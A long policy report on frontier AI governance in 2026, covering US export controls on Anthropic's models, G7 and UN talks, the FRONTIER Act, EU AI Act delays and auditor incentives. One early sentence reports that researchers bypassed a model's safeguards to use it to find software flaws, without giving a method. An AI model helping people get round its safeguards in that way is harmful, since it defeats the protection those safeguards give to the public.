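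The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found they could identify the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard for recalls to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its complaint about the process doesn't depend on who was right about the flaws.

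The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable was back on sale the next day. Anthropic had added the new classifier that CAISI tested. It had also promised government testers more early access to its models and safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and prompt warning of serious weaknesses. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

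The government kept a say over access after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still working with officials on which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, which developers used to decide themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

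The order gave the administration leverage over its allies, because the governments that had lost access were about to have dinner with the Commerce Secretary. But there is no good evidence that the administration issued it for that reason. The security explanation is plausible, and the order ended after the safeguards changed.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The G7 leaders met in Evian three days after the letter. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, reported for Reuters that the idea was to let selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models. Before the order, some foreign organisations had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses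 in their own systems, including in hospitals, power and water, so the allies were partly bargaining for access they had had the week before.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest. She argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, because "our financial systems are interconnected" (The National, 2026). She has a point, since a bank in Frankfurt that can't find its own software flaws endangers banks in New York. Emmanuel Macron approached the companies as well as the White House and discussed options with Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

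Canadian prime minister Mark Carney was less trusting, saying the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Canada had announced a plan that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks the other members intend to seek American models while spending heavily to reduce their dependence on them.

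The summit ended without a scheme, and none of the nine declarations the leaders adopted was devoted to frontier AI. In their statement on growth, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the leaders turned to finance ministers and central bank governors, whose task, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), is to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron went further in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), announcing that democracies would build a platform to set common standards and keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it.

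Washington developed a trusted partner programme, but it isn't clear that this is the one the allies wanted. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a scheme that gives companies advanced models before their public release, with no public explanation of who qualifies. The scheme resembles the early access for infrastructure operators in Trump's June executive order, and nothing in it guarantees foreign governments anything.

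In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, saying that the companies were American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph newspaper, cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute therefore kept its access to models before release, but that access evidently depends on the White House as well as on the companies.

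Using access this way can weaken the government that does it. In a hypothetical example, a bank in an allied country values an American model at 10 and a Chinese open model, which it can download and run itself, at 7. Washington can then ask for concessions worth up to 3 in exchange for access. But if the American model has a one-in-five chance of disappearing without notice, and the bank would lose 5 if it did, the model's expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. That is the same as the Chinese model's value, so Washington no longer has any leverage.

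The number of firms switching to Chinese models is unknown, but participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that several were doing so where American models were less accessible or affordable. ICAS (2026), a Washington think tank on relations with China, reports growing interest among Western companies in a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. ICAS also expects the United States to settle on tiered access, with its own agencies and selected companies first and close allies later. This would be more predictable, which might restore some of the leverage. Chinese regulators are reportedly considering limits on foreign access to their own best models too, and if they impose them, the bank might also lose its alternative.

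### Three answers in five weeks

Most governments have no leading AI company at home. By July, they all had to work out how to get capable AI, and a say over its dangers, without depending on the goodwill of one government. Three answers came out of meetings in Evian, Geneva and Shanghai.

| | Evian, 15–17 June | Geneva, 6–7 July | Shanghai, 16–20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide | A group of democracies, with AI companies in the room | All UN members, with scientific advice | Members of a new organisation that China proposed |
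| On access | Possible admission as a trusted partner | A call for guaranteed access for developing countries | Training, cooperation centres and open models |
| On danger | Common standards, to follow | Shared scientific evidence | AI under human control, as a principle |
| What was missing | China | Any power to decide | Western governments |

Xi Jinping used the Shanghai conference to criticise the American approach without naming it. He opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, Fortune (2026) reported. He also offered help to other countries. Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places average fewer than eight a year for each of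 some 130 developing countries, which supports the view of participants in the July discussion that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through its diplomacy.

Chinese ministries also issued an action plan in Shanghai covering eight areas, from data and computing power to standards and ethics (Global Times, *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026). The plan is a Chinese government document, not the new organisation's programme.

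The American approach fits a pattern of forum shopping, with the administration putting its effort into small groups where it could set the terms. Lutnick discussed access in Evian, while in Geneva a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and growth. Between the two meetings, the State Department held its own summit for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which grew to 24 signatories.

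China's behaviour is harder to classify. A Chinese official said in June that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to China Daily (2026), but a month later China founded a body outside the UN. This looks like competitive regime creation, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. China may care more about having a second channel that it controls than about weakening the UN's role.

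France best meets the strict test. Macron sought a platform of democracies in June. In September, France raised the same concerns about frontier AI at the UN Security Council, where the American representative rejected any new global structure. In Paris in November, Macron gathered governments and companies willing to sign a text. He got an agreement by leaving out the reluctant powers, as the landmine ban's backers had done, but it is far weaker than the landmine treaty.

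Smaller countries mostly didn't choose between forums, because they could join all of them. Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica in late June and to the Shanghai organisation three weeks later. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the Chinese agreement. Joining several forums causes these countries few problems as long as none requires anything that another forbids. It also suggests that the rivalry is so far more about who convenes the meetings than about what the rules should say, since the meetings in the three cities produced no rule that a developer could break.

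### One body or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp set out the arguments for and against a single organisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single organisation would have more political weight and be cheaper to run and take part in. If well designed, it could also discourage forum shopping. But large organisations are slow, and one that can't adapt may fail all at once. It would also have to trade strictness against breadth of membership, because rules that everybody will accept are usually weak. They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether to centralise, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

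The summer of 2026 gave some support to the point about cost. In the week of 6 July, Geneva hosted the UN dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society. Another meeting followed in Shanghai ten days later. A foreign ministry with two AI specialists can't cover all of these meetings, while the American and Chinese governments can send a team to each.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the jobs that need doing and describes four possible institutions. The last column compares them with what existed in December 2026.

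| Proposed institution | Its job | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | The UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | None; the OECD and the network of testing institutes do small parts |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Chinese training offers and the trusted partners idea, in rival versions |
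| AI Safety Project | Joint safety research with ample computing power and access to models | The testing institutes, on a far smaller scale |

Governments have thus created the institution that asks least of them, and the one that would set and check standards is still missing.

The jobs also interfere with each other. A body that spreads access to the strongest models spreads their dangers too, so whoever runs it will want to set conditions on access. Most countries accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Sam Altman has suggested as a model, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. A trusted partners scheme could grow into a similar arrangement if its conditions were public and concerned safety. At present a country can't know what it would have to do to qualify, so the scheme gives it no reason to improve its safeguards.

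In the Brookings article discussed earlier, Kerry and colleagues argue against a central body. They think AI changes too fast and has too many uses for any one organisation to keep up. They compare AI governance to the internet, which works without a central authority because many technical bodies agree on standards and traffic can take another route if one route fails. Like-minded countries can cooperate more closely in small groups while wider forums look for narrower common ground.

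Kerry and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the internet. The internet's loose governance let harmful information spread, and engineers had to add security afterwards, which was expensive but survivable. That is a poor precedent for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because the first failure may do more harm than anyone can repair. A network seems right for comparing test methods or sharing evidence, where mistakes can be corrected and duplication is useful. It seems much less suited to deciding when to stop a dangerous model, because one country outside the agreement can undo the others' efforts.

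The Financial Stability Board, to which Carney compared Altman's proposed forum at Evian, is something between a network and a central authority. Its members are the main financial authorities of 24 countries and the EU. The board can't compel anyone, but members promise to adopt agreed standards and let their peers review whether they have. Each year it also publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI version could list the developers that need the closest scrutiny and check whether their governments were providing it.

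This is the most promising of the designs, since it needs no new treaty and leaves existing bodies to do their work. The board's recommendations matter because each member has regulators with legal power over its banks. The design's one serious gap is that the United States, which has the most important AI developers, has no federal equivalent for frontier models, so an AI board could recommend a test that no American official had the authority to require.

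Membership would matter as well. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, but an AI version that grew out of the G7 would exclude it. Britain's plan to pursue global standards in 2027 through the G20, which includes China, is more useful in this respect than Macron's platform of democracies.

### What the countries in between want

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. That priority is reasonable for a government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity. Most other groups put safety first.

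Access alone wouldn't satisfy these governments. The UN panel argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. The June order was a stronger example of this inequality, because it showed that officials in Washington can end a country's access to a rented model with a letter. This helps explain why governments with little interest in Chinese ideas about AI might still join a Chinese organisation. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders, and at least three more African countries signed two weeks later, although participants in the July discussion dismissed the launch as mostly optics, with few African members.

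Rivalry has often worked in developing countries' favour. In 2024 the United States and China each put an AI resolution to the UN General Assembly, partly to win these countries over, and each supported the other's. China's training places and America's Pax Silica money are aimed at the same countries. Two separate scientific reports, one from the UN panel and one that began at the Bletchley summit, have identified many of the same risks, which makes both harder to dismiss. In all these cases a country could accept both sides' offers.

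Cooperation breaks down over things that one side can withhold, such as chips, the newest models and places on a list of trusted partners. Some of the July participants feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would harden the division into two camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. If an agent built to Chinese standards can't deal with a bank that follows American ones, Kazakhstan will find it much harder to belong to both groups.

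## Who has authority over AI companies inside a country or the EU?

Governments and the EU can fine an AI company or take its model off the market, which none of the international forums can do. But politicians in both the United States and the EU still disagree about who should regulate the companies. US federal politicians keep trying to stop the states from regulating AI developers, although Congress itself has passed no safety law for those developers. The EU has one law, which divides the work between the European Commission and national authorities. The main dispute there has been over how soon to apply it.

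### Five attempts to override the states

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one on the same subject. In the United States, it rests on the Constitution's supremacy clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes pre-emption from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends the states' power to regulate and doesn't have to put anything in its place.

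Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Fortune (2025) counted more than 700 state AI bills that March. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* warned of up to 50 safety standards, each with its own reporting agency.

| Date | Attempt | State rules affected | Federal replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
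| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Clause in the defence bill | State AI laws | None agreed | House leaders looked for another bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws that federal lawyers choose to challenge | None | Signed, but can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Sponsors moved its safety rules to a narrower bill |
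| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Not law by early December 2026 |

The Senate's July 2025 vote on the moratorium on state AI laws followed an attempt to shorten it to five years. Anthropic opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from regulating AI without offering a federal alternative. That December, technology companies and the White House's AI chief tried again to block state laws, this time through the annual defence bill, until Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

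President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes as the next attempt after those failures. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump instead directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order put the White House in conflict with states from California to South Dakota, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws through legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the proposal.

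Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that major pre-emption laws have typically had support from both parties and that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area. Differences between state laws are seldom enough to justify pre-emption. The industry must also form a national market, in which the savings from a single rule outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI meets this condition unusually well because developers sell the same model in every state. But the moratorium covered nearly the whole field and offered the other party nothing in return, which may help explain why the early attempts failed.

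### The Great American AI Act

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released on 4 June. The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the federal government. They would also have to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

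*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft federal law the best federal framework yet proposed, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written. The argument for a federal law is that the federal government has more capacity to regulate than a state does. California can make a developer publish a safety framework, but it has no realistic way to make the framework informative. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies by publishing a document that covers its safety practices in cursory terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents, and it has far more experience of writing complex rules than any state agency. Bullock concedes that the benefit depends on a department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

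The word "development" caused the trouble, because the draft defined it to include training, fine-tuning and pre-release testing. If a state required companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat what looks like a rule about use as a rule about development. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way when it struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

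Bullock therefore expected the draft to override much more than the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have stopped states from responding to whatever models could do from 2027 through 2029, which Bullock considered the bigger drawback.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor into a ceiling. Congress chose a floor in the Clean Air Act, which, as the Center for American Progress points out, lets states keep stronger protections than the federal baseline.

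### What the FRONTIER Act would change

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, promising a "uniform national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar state rules for developers on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The sponsors matched pre-emption to the functions the federal government would take over, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

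This answers much of Bullock's objection but creates new problems. The three-year limit is gone, and ARI, Carson's group, objects that pre-emption would begin at once, although a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. Illinois, which has passed its own audit requirement, could lose it long before any federal audit took place. States also could not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but the wording is unclear, and a court would have to decide whether a law already in force, such as California's, counts as new.

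The bill would also settle who in Washington can stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The procedure has deadlines:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, with its basis and the conditions for lifting it. If time allows, the developer first gets a chance to fix the problem.
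2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

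Under the bill, Anthropic would have received reasons and a list of conditions when the government restricted its newest models in June. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the models might still have been off the market for 18 days without court review. The administration could also argue that the bill's limits don't apply to restrictions based on "national security", the reason it gave in June, because that is different from imminent catastrophic risk.

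### Where the bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further step by 9 September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to doing so. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. By late September, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'*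 (2026).

Democrats won those elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto a bill. He wants to override state laws and most Democrats want duties for developers, so the obvious bargain is still the one Obernolte and Trahan designed, probably with stricter duties. Leicht argued early in 2026 that the best time to pass AI policy would be just after the midterms, before the presidential primaries make compromise harder.

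### The companies' terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all supported a single federal rule, but on different terms. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which voluntarily let a federal institute review their models should be protected from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". By June 2026 OpenAI's terms had changed. Under its "reverse federalism" plan, Congress would first write the three states' laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would also make CAISI the main government body for evaluating frontier models.

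Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks that requires independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Google asked the White House for federal pre-emption of state laws in 2025. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed California's SB 53, arguing that disclosure might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

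These terms matter most if Congress does nothing. In that case, state laws stay in force under Anthropic's terms. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a company could have avoided those laws by agreeing to tests that the government had no power to require.

### Brussels and the national capitals

The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, including "high-risk" ones such as hiring tools, credit scoring and medical devices. They also enforce the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring.

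Suppose a German bank uses an American model in a tool that decides who gets a loan, and the tool starts to turn down women with good credit. A German authority investigates the tool, but the cause may lie in the model, which the authority doesn't supervise. It can ask the EU's AI Office in Brussels to get information about the model from the American developer. This avoids separate investigations of the same model by 27 member states, though the German case may have to wait while the AI Office handles many other requests.

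Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed taking on more of the work itself, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI Office would become the sole supervisor of most AI systems that run on their provider's own model, such as a chatbot offered by the company that built the model behind it. Centralisation in the EU differs from centralisation in the US because the Commission already enforces a detailed law, while Washington has mostly tried to remove state rules before agreeing on federal ones.

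The Omnibus is better known for delaying duties on AI. It moved the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first duties were due.

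Businesses and governments had pressed for this delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, and Germany and France later backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The Commission's own explanation was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late.

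The American threats probably mattered less than the other pressures. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have postponed the rules for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers. Those rules kept their timetable, and the Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026. The delayed high-risk duties also fall on European banks, manufacturers and software firms. Their complaints had some merit, since a company that must certify a product before the standard is finished may pay for the work twice. People rejected by a biased hiring tool must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

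### Races in both directions

Governments can compete for business through their rules, which economists and lawyers call "regulatory competition". This can make rules laxer, as when one state drops a costly safety test to attract a laboratory and its neighbour does the same, but it can also make them stricter.

A company can avoid a rule by moving only if the rule depends on where the company is located. California's law applies to a developer in Texas that offers its model to Californians, so a large market can spread its standards beyond its borders. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which other states and some carmakers adopted. That could happen only because Congress had let California exceed the federal standard. A federal ceiling on AI rules would prevent California from spreading stricter AI standards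 in the same way.

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". Companies apply EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and running separate versions would cost more than complying everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules into their own laws, sometimes because their companies already follow them.

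In an invented example, a company makes a yearly profit of $200 million in the EU and $600 million elsewhere. Complying with a new EU rule costs $40 million. Selling the compliant version in the rest of the world costs another $25 million, because some customers find it slower. The company could instead maintain a second, unrestricted version for those customers. The table shows its total profit in millions of dollars.

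| Choice | Second version costs $35m | Second version costs $10m | Second version costs $35m, but EU profit is only $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | **735** | 735 | 585 |
| Keep two versions | 725 | **750** | 575 |
| Leave the EU | 600 | 600 | **600** |

In the first case, complying everywhere costs the company $25 million more than complying only in Europe, but a second version would cost $35 million, so the company follows the EU rule everywhere. In the second case, a separate version for Europe is cheap, so the company follows the rule only there. In the third, selling in Europe isn't worth the cost of complying, so Europeans lose access to the product.

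Rules about training should spread to other countries most easily, because a separate version of a frontier model could require a second training run. Companies can limit features, labels or filters to the countries that require them, so rules about these should spread least.

### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

So far there is more evidence that the conditions exist for EU rules to affect AI companies' behavior abroad than that the rules have had this effect. A developer that tests a model to comply with EU law has also tested the model it sells in other countries, such as Brazil. But the large developers were testing for dangerous capabilities before the EU required it, so the law doesn't account for all of this testing. Some of the benefit also stays in Europe, because the detailed risk reports that companies write under the EU's code of practice go to the AI Office, and foreign regulators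 don't automatically see them.

There is also evidence of the other two choices. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This resembles the third column, but for one product rather than the whole company. South Korea's law came after the EU's, but its compute threshold is ten times higher, so any copying was only partial.

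Strict rules have spread most clearly inside the United States. New York adopted much of California's text, Illinois passed a similar law, and Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act copied California's almost word for word. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) welcomed the states as "de-facto national standard-setters", while the Bloomberg Government piece complained that California could dictate policy for the whole country, so both sides evidently think the effect is real. California's influence spreads more easily because its main tool is disclosure, and anyone in the world can read a framework once a company has published it.

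The US government has also, apparently by accident, made a rule for one group that in practice applied to everyone. Its June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't run a separate service for Americans at short notice.

### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would give private bodies part of the job of regulating AI companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that companies which regulate themselves don't answer to voters. In their system, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results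 and can withdraw their licences.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House later that year, proposes a voluntary system. A developer that met a licensed private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing the model. Companies would gain certainty about their liability, and the public would get standards that companies might otherwise refuse. But an injured person could lose the right to sue the developer, so the exchange is fair only if the standards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

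If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Bullock predicts that this will happen in Illinois because developers there will pick and pay their own auditors, who will compete to cause them the least trouble. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a single industry-funded body would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope will improve methods.

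Ball's main safeguard is that a private body which loses its licence also takes away the legal protection of every developer it certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a careless body. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of the largest developers, relies on government supervision:

- Auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from.
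- An auditor loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.
- Congress's own auditors report every year on whether the private ones are truly independent.

The threat of losing a licence deters an auditor more if officials recheck its audits than if they wait for a disaster. Suppose an auditor earns an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $300 million. If leniency adds a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and officials withdraw licences only after disasters, the auditor's expected loss is $3 million, so it still profits from being lenient. If officials recheck enough audits to have a 10% chance of catching the leniency, the expected loss rises to $30 million, which is more than the auditor gains. Measuring outcomes works well for car accidents, which happen every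 day, but catastrophes are too rare to show which auditors are good. Officials would have to recheck audits themselves, which takes some of the expertise they hoped to get from the auditors.

The bill would also bar lawsuits against a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would agree to audit a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But with lawsuits almost ruled out, holding auditors to account would depend almost entirely on how strictly the Commerce Department grants and withdraws licences.

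There is good experimental evidence for a simpler remedy, which is to assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers tested the remedy on a randomly selected group of factories and also rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

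AI audits are harder to recheck than chimney inspections, but auditors could still be assigned at random and paid centrally, even if only a few firms were qualified. The Great American AI Act left developers to hire their own licensed auditors. The six companies in the White House accord will also hire their own auditors by 31 December 2026, but those auditors won't need a licence.
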